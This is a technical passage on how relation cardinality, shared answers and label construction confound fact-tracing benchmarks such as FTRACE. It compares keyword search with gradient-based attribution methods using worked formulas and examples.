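# Relation cardinality, entity popularity and answer ambiguity as confounds in fact-tracing benchmarks

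## How a fact-tracing benchmark is built and scored

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents that taught a language model a particular fact. For example, if a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", fact tracing tries to find the text it learned this from. The task is part of the wider field of training data attribution, which links a model's behaviour to examples in its training set. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) posed fact tracing as a separate problem and introduced FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for it.

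Researchers still use that benchmark's design with newer models. They take facts from a knowledge base, mark the documents that express each fact, and check whether a method ranks those documents near the top. In the original benchmark, a plain keyword search, which doesn't use the language model, beat the methods designed for attribution. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found the same with a much larger model and corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Keyword search's lead may come partly from the particular facts in the benchmarks.

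### One fact, from triple to ranking

A knowledge base stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Mishal Husain, works for, BBC). A template turns the triple into a query, which is a prompt with one entity left out, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". The missing entity, here the BBC, is the answer.

One training sentence in FTRACE is about *Star Spell*, a series the BBC broadcast in late 2005, on which Husain took over as word pronouncer. The dataset's annotations attach the triple to this sentence, so it is a labelled proponent, meaning a document that the benchmark counts as a correct source. A retrieved proponent is any document that a method ranks high, whatever its label.

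Akyürek and colleagues print the top three results of three methods for this query. All three methods rank the *Star Spell* sentence first, but their other two results differ. BM25, the keyword search, returns the same sentence with a different word blanked out, then a sentence about a man who "now works for the BBC", which the benchmark marks as wrong. TracIn, which compares gradients, returns sentences about two other people called Husain, one a Pakistani physicist and the other a man born in Kuching. The method that compares the model's internal representations returns sentences about a BBC sitcom and a cellist's recordings.

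The *Star Spell* sentence never quite says that Husain works for the BBC. A reader infers it. The label came from an automatic procedure.

### Where the documents, queries and labels come from

FTRACE has a part with real facts, FTRACE-TREx, and a part with invented ones, FTRACE-Synth. The real-fact part joins two older datasets.

The benchmark's documents are sentences from *T-REx*, in which Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) aligned 11 million triples from the knowledge base Wikidata with 6.2 million sentences from the opening summaries of 3.09 million Wikipedia articles. The alignment relies on distant supervision, the assumption that a text which mentions the entities of a known triple also expresses the triple. This assumption usually holds, but it fails in a sample record on the *T-REx* project site. The program attaches (Andorra, official language, Catalan) to the first sentence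 of the article on Andorra, where "Catalan" only introduces the country's name in that language. A later sentence in the same article states the fact directly.

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) reports test-set accuracies of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.88 for the three alignment programs. But the crowdworkers who checked T-REx judged whether the *document* mentions the triple, while FTRACE scores sentences. By the crowdworkers' standard, the Andorra label is correct because the article states the fact, even though the label is attached to the wrong sentence.

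The queries come from LAMA, a set of prompts that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to measure how many facts a model can recall. They chose 41 Wikidata relations, drew at most 1,000 facts for each, and wrote one template per relation by hand, such as "The native language of [S] is [O]". The prompts always leave out the object, which must be a single token (a word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary). This restriction made recall easier to score, but it also limited which facts fact-tracing benchmarks later inherited.

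Akyürek and colleagues joined the two datasets by identifier. The sample query on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"* is "Paul Ehrlich used to work in ___", and its record holds a triple of Wikidata codes for Ehrlich, the relation and the answer, Frankfurt. Each sentence has a list of triples in the same codes, and it counts as a labelled proponent only if one of them matches all three of the query's codes. A model could infer that Obama was born in Hawaii from "Obama was born in Honolulu", but Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that T-REx mostly misses indirect support of this kind.

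To turn the sentences into training examples, they blanked out the subject or the object of each annotated fact and trained the model to fill the gap. One sentence therefore yields several masked examples. The finished benchmark has these dimensions:

| | FTRACE-TREx |
|---|---|
| Masked training examples | 1,560,453 |
| Queries | 31,479 |
| Relations among the queries | 41 |
| Distinct subjects among the queries | 29,464 |
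| Distinct objects among the queries | 2,266 |
| Labelled proponents per query, on average | 83 |

The figure of 83 counts each masking of a sentence separately. Akyürek and colleagues scored whole sentences, giving each one the highest score that any of its maskings received.

A label on a sentence does not show that the model learned anything from it. The original training data of the model used, mT5-base (580 million parameters), already included all of Wikipedia. So Akyürek and colleagues trained it further on the masked examples and kept only the queries for which the correct answer was outside the model's top three guesses before this extra training and ranked first afterwards. The filter is sensible but imperfect, because an answer that ranked fourth beforehand can pass even though the model had plainly already learned something about that fact.

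Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use a more direct check in *Under the Influence*. They remove sentences that mention both entities of a fact, and sentences that mention only one of them unless that entity is too common. Then they train a second model from scratch on what remains and study the facts that only the first model gets right.

Cost imposed one more design decision on FTRACE. Gradient methods were too slow to score 1.5 million examples for every query, so each query got a small candidate set made up of

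- all its labelled proponents,
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest,
- 100 random examples with the same answer, and
- 100 random examples of any kind.

Scoring on a candidate set inflates the gradient methods' results because it leaves out most of the wrong documents in the corpus. When Chang and colleagues re-ran the gradient method TRAK, its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 on small candidate sets to 0.001 against all 19.6 million sentences of their version of T-REx. BM25's scores are the same as on the full corpus, because its best results are all in the candidate set. A method that loses to BM25 on the candidate set would therefore also lose on the full corpus.

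### Scoring a document by its gradient

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on a training example $z$ when the model's parameters are $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. A training step on $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters the opposite way, by $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$. To a first approximation, this step changes the loss on a query $z_q$ by

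$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\theta)^\top \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

A large positive dot product between the two gradients means that a training step on $z$ also makes the query's answer more probable. TracIn adds up this dot product over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

The raw dot product has a well-known weakness. Some examples have huge gradients whatever their content, and they crowd the top of every ranking. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues these were often long, irrelevant passages. The remedy is to divide by the lengths of both gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

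$$\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\theta)^\top \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\theta)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Akyürek and colleagues sum this cosine over checkpoints to get their TracIn score.

Influence functions, an older idea from statistics, pose a slightly different question: how would the *finished* model change if $z$ had counted a little more in training? For a model trained to the minimum of a well-behaved (convex) loss, the effect on the query's loss is proportional to

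$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the final parameters and $H$, the Hessian, for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that $z$ helped.

The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Giving one example extra weight barely moves the parameters in sharply curved directions, where the rest of the training data constrains them, but can move them a long way in nearly flat ones. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian shrinks components along the sharply curved directions and enlarges those along the flat ones. In practice, this reduces the influence of features that many examples share, such as ordinary grammar, and makes features specific to one fact stand out.

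This matrix is too large to compute for a language model. For mT5-base, it would have about $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ entries. Methods differ mainly in what they use instead. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three options: no correction (GradSim), an approximation that treats the model layer by layer (K-FAC), and TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It also mixes in the gradients of the queries, because otherwise documents that merely resembled the query template kept appearing in the results.

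Embedding similarity, a simpler method, averages the model's activations for a text at some layer into one vector and compares two texts by the cosine of their vectors. It does not measure how training on one text would change the model's prediction of the other. Akyürek and colleagues got the best results from this method at the lowest layer, which is closest to the input words, and concluded that much of the method's success comes from word similarity. Their gradient method also did best at the lowest layer, though gradients there still carry some information about context.

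### Scoring a document by its words

BM25 dates from the search engines of the 1990s, and Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out the theory behind it. It treats a text as a bag of words and ignores their order. Akyürek and colleagues use this version:

$$\sum_{t \in z_q} \log\!\left(\frac{N+1}{N_t}\right)\times\left(\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left((1-b)+b\,\dfrac{L(z)}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f(z,t)}+1\right)$$

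The sum runs over the words $t$ in the query. The logarithm measures how rare a word is, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $N_t$ is the number that contain $t$. In a collection the size of FTRACE-TREx, a word found in ten examples gets about 17 times the weight of a word found in half of them. For the Husain query, nearly all the weight falls on "Mishal" and "Husain", and very little on "for".

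The fraction measures how prominent the word $t$ is in the document $z$, where $f(z,t)$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in $z$. In a document of average length, one occurrence makes the fraction 1. Each further occurrence adds less, and the fraction never exceeds $k_1+1$, which limits how much a document's score can rise from repeating a name. $L(z)$ is the length of the document (here $L$ denotes length, not loss), and $L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average length. The constant $b$ sets how many more occurrences a long document needs to reach the same value. The final $+1$ comes from a variant called BM25+. In the formula as written, it adds the same amount to every document's score for a given query, so it does not change the ranking of documents.

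Akyürek and colleagues left BM25's parameters $k_1$ and $b$ at their default values but tuned the other methods at length. They also built the BM25 query from both the prompt and the answer. The query therefore contains "Mishal", "Husain", "works", "for" and "BBC", and a sentence that mentions both entities of the fact scores high almost by construction. The labels also come from programs that look for sentences containing both entities.

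### What the scores measure

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the first labelled proponent in each ranking. If $Q$ is the set of queries and $\text{rank}_q$ the position of that first labelled proponent for query $q$, then

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}.$$

If the first labelled proponents for three queries rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the mean reciprocal rank is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.53$. Akyürek and colleagues multiply this score by 100, while Chang and colleagues leave it as is.

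MRR depends only on the rank of the highest-ranked labelled proponent, so it rises with the number of labelled proponents even if the method ranks candidates at random. With 83 labelled proponents and 300 other candidates, a random ranking puts a labelled proponent first 22% of the time. With two labelled proponents and the same 300 others, it does so 0.7% of the time.

The other common score, recall@10, has two definitions. Akyürek and colleagues define it as the share of all a query's labelled proponents that appear in the top ten. On FTRACE-Synth, 99.5% of TracIn's top ten were labelled proponents, but its recall@10 was 8% because there were far more than ten proponents to find. Chang and colleagues instead define recall@10 as the share of facts with at least one labelled proponent in the top ten.

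If a fact has 50 labelled proponents and a method places five of them in its top ten, the method scores 10% on that fact under the 2022 definition, where even a perfect method could score only 20%. Under the 2024 definition, the same result counts as a full success. Facts with many labelled proponents lower recall@10 under the 2022 definition and raise it under the 2024 definition, so recall@10 values from the two benchmarks should not be compared.

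These scores all take the labels as the truth. Chang and colleagues added one that needs no labels, the tail-patch score. They take the finished model, run one further training step on a single retrieved document with the original training settings, and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. They repeat this for each of the top ten documents, always starting again from the finished model, and average over documents and queries:

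$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Big[\,p_{\theta'_i}(a_q \mid q) - p_{\theta}(a_q \mid q)\Big],$$

where $a_q$ is the answer and $\theta'_i$ the parameters after the step on the $i$-th document. The ideal experiment would retrain the model without the document, but nobody can afford that for thousands of queries on a large model. The tail-patch score is a cheap stand-in, and it measures what a document would add at the end of training, which may differ from what it contributed the first time round. Whether a document can deserve credit without stating the fact is a separate dispute, and the tail-patch score exists largely because of it.

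A score that doesn't use labels still depends on which facts are chosen, because an answer's probability has little room to rise if it is already high. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, TrackStar's documents raised the answer's probability about twice as much on facts the model got wrong as on facts it got right.

### When a feature of the facts is a confound

Including facts that are hard to trace does not by itself make a benchmark bad. A feature of the chosen facts is a confound when it changes methods' scores but is not part of the ability being tested, which here is finding the documents from which the model learned the fact. If the feature changes every method's score by the same amount, the ranking of methods stays the same, but scores from different benchmarks are no longer comparable. It is worse if the feature affects methods unequally, because the ranking can then depend on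 which facts were sampled, and a method such as BM25 that leads on one sample might not lead on another.

Researchers already treat word overlap between query and document as a confound. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that earlier benchmarks favoured methods that detect this overlap, and they paraphrase part of their data to remove it. Rewording can remove overlap without changing the facts, but four other features come with the facts themselves.

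Relation cardinality is the number of objects a subject can have under a relation, and the number of subjects an object can have. A country usually has one capital, but a comedian may also be an actor. If the benchmark lists only one of those occupations, a document that supports the other can count as wrong. A shared answer, such as "English" or "United States", is correct for many facts, so a model can often guess it without having learned anything about the subject. Fact frequency is the number of training documents that mention both entities of a fact. It limits how many labelled proponents there can be and affects how early in training the model learns the fact. An ambiguous name refers to more than one thing. Australia and the United Kingdom each have a Victoria Park, for example, so a query that gives only the name does not specify which park a document must be about.

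## Relations that allow more than one answer

FTRACE gives each query a single answer, even where the relation allows several. It can therefore count a document as an error when the document states a different correct answer. How often this happens depends on the type of relation and on which entity the query leaves out.

### Four types of relation

The usual rule for sorting relations comes from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), a paper on filling gaps in knowledge bases. For each relation, they average the number of objects per subject and the number of subjects per object. If a dataset has $F_r$ facts with relation $r$, covering $S_r$ different subjects and $O_r$ different objects, the averages are

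$$\text{objects per subject} = \frac{F_r}{S_r}, \qquad \text{subjects per object} = \frac{F_r}{O_r}.$$

An average below 1.5 counts as "one" and anything higher as "many". A relation with 1.2 subjects per object and 3.2 objects per subject is therefore one-to-many, or 1-N. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SimKGC*, applied the rule to a large extract of Wikidata. These examples are theirs:

| Type | Subjects per object | Objects per subject | Example |
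|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | one | one | capital of |
| N-1 | many | one | place of birth |
| 1-N | one | many | child |
| N-M | many | many | cast member |

A relation's type depends on which facts the dataset contains. For example, "child" counts as 1-N here even though every child has two parents, presumably because the data often list only one of them.

A relation's type is also based on an average. If 60% of subjects have one object and 40% have two, the average is 1.4 and the relation counts as having one object per subject. Official languages are a borderline case. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) uses a country's language as its example of an N-1 relation, while *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum, 2023) includes official languages among seven LAMA relations that can have several correct objects. Both descriptions are reasonable,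 since many countries have one official language and some have several.

Petroni and colleagues sorted LAMA's 41 relations by type and reported how often BERT-large, an early Google language model, ranked the expected answer first:

| Type | Relations | Facts | BERT-large correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 2 | 937 | 74.5% |
| N-1 | 23 | 20,006 | 34.2% |
| N-M | 16 | 13,096 | 24.3% |

LAMA has no 1-N relations. Its N-M relations, such as occupations and borders, supply 38% of the facts. Differences in accuracy between relation types are hard to attribute to cardinality, because the relations differ in many other ways and only two are 1-1.

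### The effect of the masked side

The number of entities that could correctly fill the blank in a query depends on which entity is missing. "X was born in ___" has one correct answer, while "___ was born in Paris" has thousands, although the relation is the same. An N-1 relation therefore gives a single-answer query if the object is missing and a many-answer query if the subject is. Only a 1-1 relation gives one answer whichever entity is missing, and LAMA's two 1-1 relations contain less than 3% of its facts.

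LAMA's prompts ask for the object, so prompts for its N-1 relations, in which many subjects can share one object, have a single correct answer. In FTRACE, Akyürek and colleagues use queries that, like the training sentences, can leave out either entity, and an N-1 query that leaves out the subject can have several true answers. Their dataset statistics do not separate queries by which entity is masked, so readers cannot tell from the relation types alone how many FTRACE queries have several true answers.

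Accuracy in completing knowledge-base facts can depend heavily on which entity is masked. Bordes and colleagues tested a system that had to supply the missing entity. On N-1 relations, it placed the correct object in its top ten 66.7% of the time but the correct subject only 18.2% of the time. On 1-N relations, it did better on subjects than on objects. These results are from what they call the filtered setting, which removes from the ranking any other true answers the dataset lists.

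The filter cannot remove true answers that the dataset lacks. Wang and colleagues asked people to check a random sample of 100 predictions that the filtered scoring had marked as wrong. They found that 24% of these "errors" were correct when the system had to predict the object, and 74% when it had to predict the subject. In one case, the dataset's answer for a person born in St. Louis was Timothy P. Green, and the system predicted William Douglas Guthrie, a boxer who was also born there.

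This test used predicted facts rather than retrieved documents, but the facts came from Wikidata, as T-REx's do, so FTRACE's labels probably have similar gaps.

### Germany, Algeria and their neighbours

Germany has nine neighbours, but Wiland and colleagues report that LAMA accepts only Poland as the answer to "Germany shares a border with ___" and counts Denmark as a mistake. They say the same problem affects every N-M relation in LAMA. This seems to conflict with the account by Petroni and colleagues, who describe removing other valid objects before ranking (the filtered setting). That filter would still not remove any neighbour absent from their data.

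Fact tracing moves the problem from answers to documents, and FTRACE applies no such filter to its sentences: only a match on the full triple counts. Some invented sentences show the effect on the Poland query:

| Sentence | Status for the answer "Poland" |
|---|---|
| "Germany borders Poland along the Oder." | Labelled proponent |
| "Germany shares a border with Denmark." | Error, though it is true and repeats the query's wording |
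| "Germany borders Denmark, Poland, France and six other countries." | Labelled proponent |
| "The leaders of Germany and Poland met in Berlin." | Labelled proponent if the alignment program attached the border triple |

The list sentence would also be a labelled proponent for the Denmark and France queries. A real sentence of this kind appears in the subset of FTRACE that Hugging Face hosts for DATE-LM, the benchmark of Jiao and colleagues. It lists all of Algeria's neighbours: Tunisia, Libya, Morocco, Western Sahara, Mauritania, Mali and Niger. The dataset turns it into six training examples, five that each blank out a different neighbour and one that blanks out Algeria. Each example is labelled with the triples for all seven borders.

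The example that trains the model to answer "Mali" is thus labelled a proponent for the query whose answer is "Tunisia", because its text still contains the word "Tunisia". A gradient method can still get full credit through the version that masks "Tunisia", because Akyürek and colleagues score each sentence by its best-scoring masked version.

A benchmark that scored the six versions separately would treat the methods unequally. BM25 pools the input and output words, so it cannot distinguish the versions, whereas each version's gradient comes from predicting a different word.

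Chang and colleagues' model learns to predict every word of a passage, not just blanks, so the passage's gradient is a sum over all its words. If the seven neighbours contribute perpendicular gradients of equal length, and the other words are ignored, the cosine between the gradient of the whole sentence and the part about Tunisia is $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$. A sentence about Tunisia alone would score 1. For BM25, the six extra names only make the sentence longer. Real gradients are less tidy, but this is one way list sentences could hurt a gradient method more than a keyword search.

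The labels for the Algeria sentence also include borders it never mentions, such as the one between Tunisia and Libya. Another sentence in the subset states that people speak Berber languages in Morocco, Algeria, Libya, Tunisia, northern Mali and northern Niger, and its labels include Algeria's border with Tunisia. By these labels, the sentence about languages is a correct source for that border, while a sentence stating only that Algeria borders Niger would count as an incorrect one.

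### When the model's "wrong" answer is true

To study the causes of their 8-billion-parameter model's mistakes, Chang and colleagues took 1,592 queries that it had answered wrongly by the benchmark's standard. For each answer the model gave, they used TrackStar to retrieve ten passages from C4, the web corpus of 365 million texts on which they had trained the model. A separate model then judged whether each passage entailed that answer.

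TrackStar retrieved an entailing passage for 28.5% of the answers marked wrong. These passages made up 7.1% of everything it retrieved. Many of the answers turned out to be correct alternatives to the expected ones. When asked for Ricky Gervais's occupation, for example, the model answered "actor", while the benchmark's answer was "comedian". The top passage, a fan's blog post, supports both answers because it calls him a "brilliant British actor, director and writer" and, in the next sentence, a comedian.

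The 28.5% figure does not measure how many answers were actually correct, because Chang and colleagues do not count alternative correct answers separately and some of their examples come from ambiguous names such as Victoria Park. In a manual check, the model that judged entailment had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Chang and colleagues later cleaned the set by hand and kept 966 of the wrong predictions. The 39% they removed is no better as an estimate, because it includes answers that ignored the prompt's format as well as clearly ambiguous facts.

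These facts remained even after Chang and colleagues removed every fact for which their data listed more than one correct answer, such as the countries that border France. The Gervais fact was presumably kept because the data listed only one of his occupations. A filter built on a knowledge base can't account for correct answers missing from it, and the filtered setting has the same limitation.

This analysis concerns answers that the benchmark wrongly scored as false. There is only an anecdote here to suggest that the benchmark also penalises TrackStar for retrieving documents about other true answers. For the query "Michel Sardou works as", with the expected answer "actor", TrackStar's top passage describes the stage lighting on Sardou's concert tour. That fits "singer", which is also true of him, but doesn't support "actor". However, the passage might rank high just because it contains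 his full name.

### Do these relations penalise gradient methods more?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Many benchmark queries have several true answers.
2. The labels count a document as an error if it states only one of the other answers.
3. Gradient methods rank such documents high, because they teach the model about the same subject and relation.
4. Keyword search ranks them lower, because the expected answer is one of its search words.

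If all four hold, multi-answer relations widen BM25's lead for a reason unrelated to finding the source of a fact.

The matching rule guarantees that other answers are labelled as errors, at least where the alignment program worked properly. It is less certain that many of the scored queries have several answers. Such queries are common in LAMA, but Akyürek and colleagues scored a query only if its expected answer ranked first after fine-tuning. The prompt "Germany shares a border with ___" is the same whichever neighbour is the expected answer, so only one neighbour can rank first. This selection therefore probably removed facts with several answers more often than other facts.

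The way BM25 works only partly supports the claim about keyword search. "Poland" is a fairly rare word, so a sentence that contains it scores a good deal higher than it would without it. But "Germany shares a border with Denmark" matches every other word of the query, including "shares" and "border", and could easily outrank a correct sentence with different wording, such as one about the Oder. Nobody has published BM25's error rate on such cases, so any estimate of how often the answer word prevents these errors is a guess.

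The weakest premise is the one about gradient methods. One objection is that the query already specifies which fact is meant, because a gradient method computes the gradient for the answer "Poland" given the prompt "Germany shares a border with ___". On this view, returning a sentence about Denmark is a real mistake, and the label correctly marks it as one.

The reply is sound as far as the labels go. If the task is to find the source of one particular triple, other true triples are not sources of it. It also has some support from the mathematics. Suppose a model knows all nine neighbours and gives each a probability of 1/9. A language model scores each possible answer $a$ by comparing its internal state with a vector $w_a$. Let $\bar{w}$ be the average of these vectors over the nine neighbours. For the same prompt, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last internal state is $\bar{w}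 - w_a$. The alignment between the Poland query and a training example with the answer $a$ is then

$$(\bar{w} - w_{\text{Poland}})^\top(\bar{w} - w_a).$$

The nine differences $\bar{w} - w_a$ add up to zero. Averaged over the eight other neighbours, the alignment is therefore

$$-\tfrac{1}{8}\,\lVert \bar{w} - w_{\text{Poland}} \rVert^2,$$

which is negative. Training the model to answer "Denmark" takes probability away from "Poland", because the probabilities must sum to one. In this situation a gradient method should push the Denmark sentence *down* the ranking, contrary to the argument.

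The assumption that a model knows several of a country's neighbours is realistic. With the best prompt Singhania and colleagues found, BERT-large's first guess was a correct neighbour 84.9% of the time.

Earlier in training, the sign can be different. A model that has learned nothing about borders spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, so $\bar{w}$ is an average over all words. The vectors for "Poland" and "Denmark" probably differ from that average in similar ways, since both are names of European countries. Training on either example therefore moves the model toward answering with a country, and the alignment is positive. TracIn adds up scores from several checkpoints, so it may mix the two effects. The calculation also assumes identical prompts, which are rare among real sentences.

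Multi-answer facts may suit gradient methods. A model that divides its probability among Germany's nine neighbours assigns only part of it to Poland, so the gradient for that query does not shrink to nearly zero, as it can for a fact with one well-known answer.

Experiments give only indirect evidence on who is right. Akyürek and colleagues report MRR for the relation alone as well as for the full fact. If TracIn often ranked sentences about other neighbours first, this looser score should be much higher than the strict one, but it was 64.0 against 62.4. For BM25 the two scores were 79.3 and 77.6, so both methods gained about the same small amount. The looser score deserves little weight, though, because the paper describes it only briefly and, on a second set of queries, some of its values fell slightly below the strict ones, which should be impossible if it simply accepts more sentences.

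Chang and colleagues split their results by whether the model had answered correctly, but always traced the benchmark's own answer. Facts with several true answers should be more common among the wrongly answered ones, because a true answer that differs from the benchmark's counts as a mistake, as "actor" did. TrackStar's MRR was slightly higher on the wrongly answered facts (0.379) than on the correctly answered ones (0.358), whereas it should be lower if having several answers hurts gradient methods. BM25's MRR hardly changed (0.593 against 0.591). Saturation could be hiding a penalty for TrackStar, because it lowers the gradient signal on facts the model already knows.

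The FTRACE-Synth results fit the argument better. The dataset has 50,000 random facts connecting 5,000 invented entities through 37 relations. If the facts are spread evenly, a subject with at least one object under a relation has about 1.14 objects on average, and the same is true of subjects per object. By the rule of Bordes and colleagues, practically every relation is then 1-1. TracIn beat BM25, with an MRR of 100 against 87.7. But Akyürek and colleagues designed the dataset to reduce word overlap and to exclude facts the model already knew, and either change could explain the reversal.

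A direct test would compare the methods on single-answer and multi-answer queries from the same benchmark and record which side was masked. Neither Akyürek and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues report such scores. The closest substitute is Chang and colleagues' main T-REx result, which excludes facts with several listed answers. BM25 still led TrackStar, with an MRR of 0.592 against 0.365. In DATE-LM's subset, where the labels still include border facts, Jiao and colleagues found a wider gap with the small model Pythia-1b, with BM25 scoring 0.680 and the best gradient method 0.350. The models and collections differ too much to attribute the wider gap to cardinality. However, the filtered result makes it unlikely that multi-answer relations account for most of BM25's lead.

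## Answers shared by many facts

A query about a person's place of birth has only one correct answer, but many other facts can share that answer. Thousands of people were born in Paris, and most documents that mention Paris don't mention the person in the query. Gradient methods tend to rank documents that contain the right answer highly even when they are about someone else, whereas BM25 gives a common answer word little weight.

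### How unevenly LAMA's answers are spread

In FTRACE, the average subject appears in 1.07 queries and the average object in 13.9, so a subject almost identifies a fact, unlike an object. The same object can also appear in different relations. For example, "France" may answer one question about capitals and hundreds about citizenship.

Within a relation, a few answers account for many of the facts. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured this for LAMA's 41 relations. On average, the most common answer covers 22% of a relation's facts, and the five most common together cover 48%.

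Some relations are far more skewed toward a single answer. According to Wiland and colleagues, "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of the queries about which continent a place is on. They attribute this to random sampling from Wikidata, which has entries for many small islands near Antarctica, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island. French accounts for 60% of the answers about native languages.

LAMA's single-token rule probably adds to the skew. Wiland and colleagues found that one version of BERT splits the names of 32% of 194 UN member states into several tokens. The rule excludes facts with those answers, so each remaining country is the answer to a larger share of the facts that are left.

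### What a model can score by guessing

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested how many LAMA facts a program can predict using only patterns in a separate set of Wikidata facts, which other researchers had collected. One program always gave the most common answer for each relation in that set. Another, a Naive Bayes classifier, also used statistical links between words in the subject's name and the answer. For example, it learned that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA.

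| Accuracy on LAMA | 1-1 | N-1 | N-M | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 0.2% | 23.2% | 11.0% | 17.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.3% | 28.6% | 21.8% | 24.6% |
| BERT-base with LAMA's prompts | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% |

Guessing fails on 1-1 relations, where answers hardly repeat, but comes fairly close to BERT on N-1 relations. BERT could have reached a similar total without guessing, by getting different facts right, so Zhong and colleagues divided the facts into the 31% that they could predict from the separate set alone and the rest. BERT answered 41.5% of the predictable facts correctly and 24.3% of the others, so it did know some facts that were hard to guess.

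Prompts tuned on example facts made guessing more common. One automatically generated prompt for the relation "position held" produced "bishop" for every LAMA subject. Zhong and colleagues even tuned prompts that got correct answers from an untrained BERT with random parameters. Most of those answers were the most frequent one for the relation.

Cao and colleagues instead changed the facts. Their dataset, WIKI-UNI, uses the same 41 relations, but every answer occurs equally often within each relation. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Its five most common predictions still covered 52% of the queries in a relation, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8%. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from harder facts, because an even spread includes more rare answers, but that would not explain why the predictions barely changed.

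In another test, Cao and colleagues hid the subject, leaving only a prompt such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT's distribution of answers correlated above 0.6 with the one it gave when it had the subjects. They also found that, for the relation "work location", replacing "used to work in" with "was born in" raised accuracy from 11% to 40%, even though it misstates the relation, because the new wording led BERT towards answers that are common in LAMA.

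Guessing makes the labels in fact tracing less reliable. If further training teaches a model to answer "Antarctica" for any obscure island, the query about Umber Island can pass FTRACE's filter, which keeps facts that the model got right only after further training. The benchmark then marks the sentence about Umber Island as the source, although the model also learned this habit from sentences about dozens of other islands. Researchers disagree about whether those other sentences deserve credit, but the benchmark doesn't label them as sources.

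### Why gradients match on the answer

The output layer of a language model is a matrix $W$ that turns the last internal state $h$ into a score for every possible answer. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities $p$. Let $y$ be the correct answer and $e_y$ a list with 1 in the position of $y$ and 0 everywhere else. With the usual loss, $-\log p_y$, the gradient for the output layer is

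$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\,h^\top.$$

For a training example with state $h'$, probabilities $p'$ and answer $y'$, the dot product of the two gradients is

$$\big[(p - e_y)\cdot(p' - e_{y'})\big]\times(h\cdot h').$$

The bracket depends on the answers and their probabilities, while $h\cdot h'$ measures how similar the two contexts are.

Take four equally likely answers, with the first one correct for the query. Then $p - e_y = (-\tfrac34, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. If the training example has the same answer, the bracket is

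$$\tfrac{9}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} = +0.75.$$

If it has a different answer, the bracket is

$$-\tfrac{3}{16} - \tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} = -0.25.$$

With 1,000 equally likely answers, the bracket is +0.999 when the answers match and −0.001 when they differ. A document with a different answer then scores close to zero, however similar its context. Even when the probabilities are unequal, the bracket for matching answers is at least $(1-p_y)(1-p'_y)$, so it is never negative.

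This preference also benefits the correct documents. A sentence that trains the model to answer "Antarctica" for Umber Island gets the full +0.75, but so does a sentence about Brooklyn Island, so only $h\cdot h'$ separates them. If the internal state mostly encodes that a continent name comes next, and very little about which island is meant, the two sentences get nearly the same score. The harm therefore grows with the number of other documents with the same answer. If an answer is almost unique to one fact, matching on it is a very good way to find the source.

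### Gradients below the output layer

Leaving the output layer out of the calculation weakens the effect but does not remove it. Training computes gradients backwards, starting from the error at the output. The gradient with respect to the last internal state is

$$W^\top(p - e_y),$$

and the gradients of all earlier layers are calculated from this vector. Two examples with the same answer and similar probabilities start from nearly the same vector. In the four-answer case, if the answers' output vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the dot products at this point are again +0.75 and −0.25. Each earlier layer then transforms the vector in a way that depends on the text, so the agreement fades as the two texts diverge.

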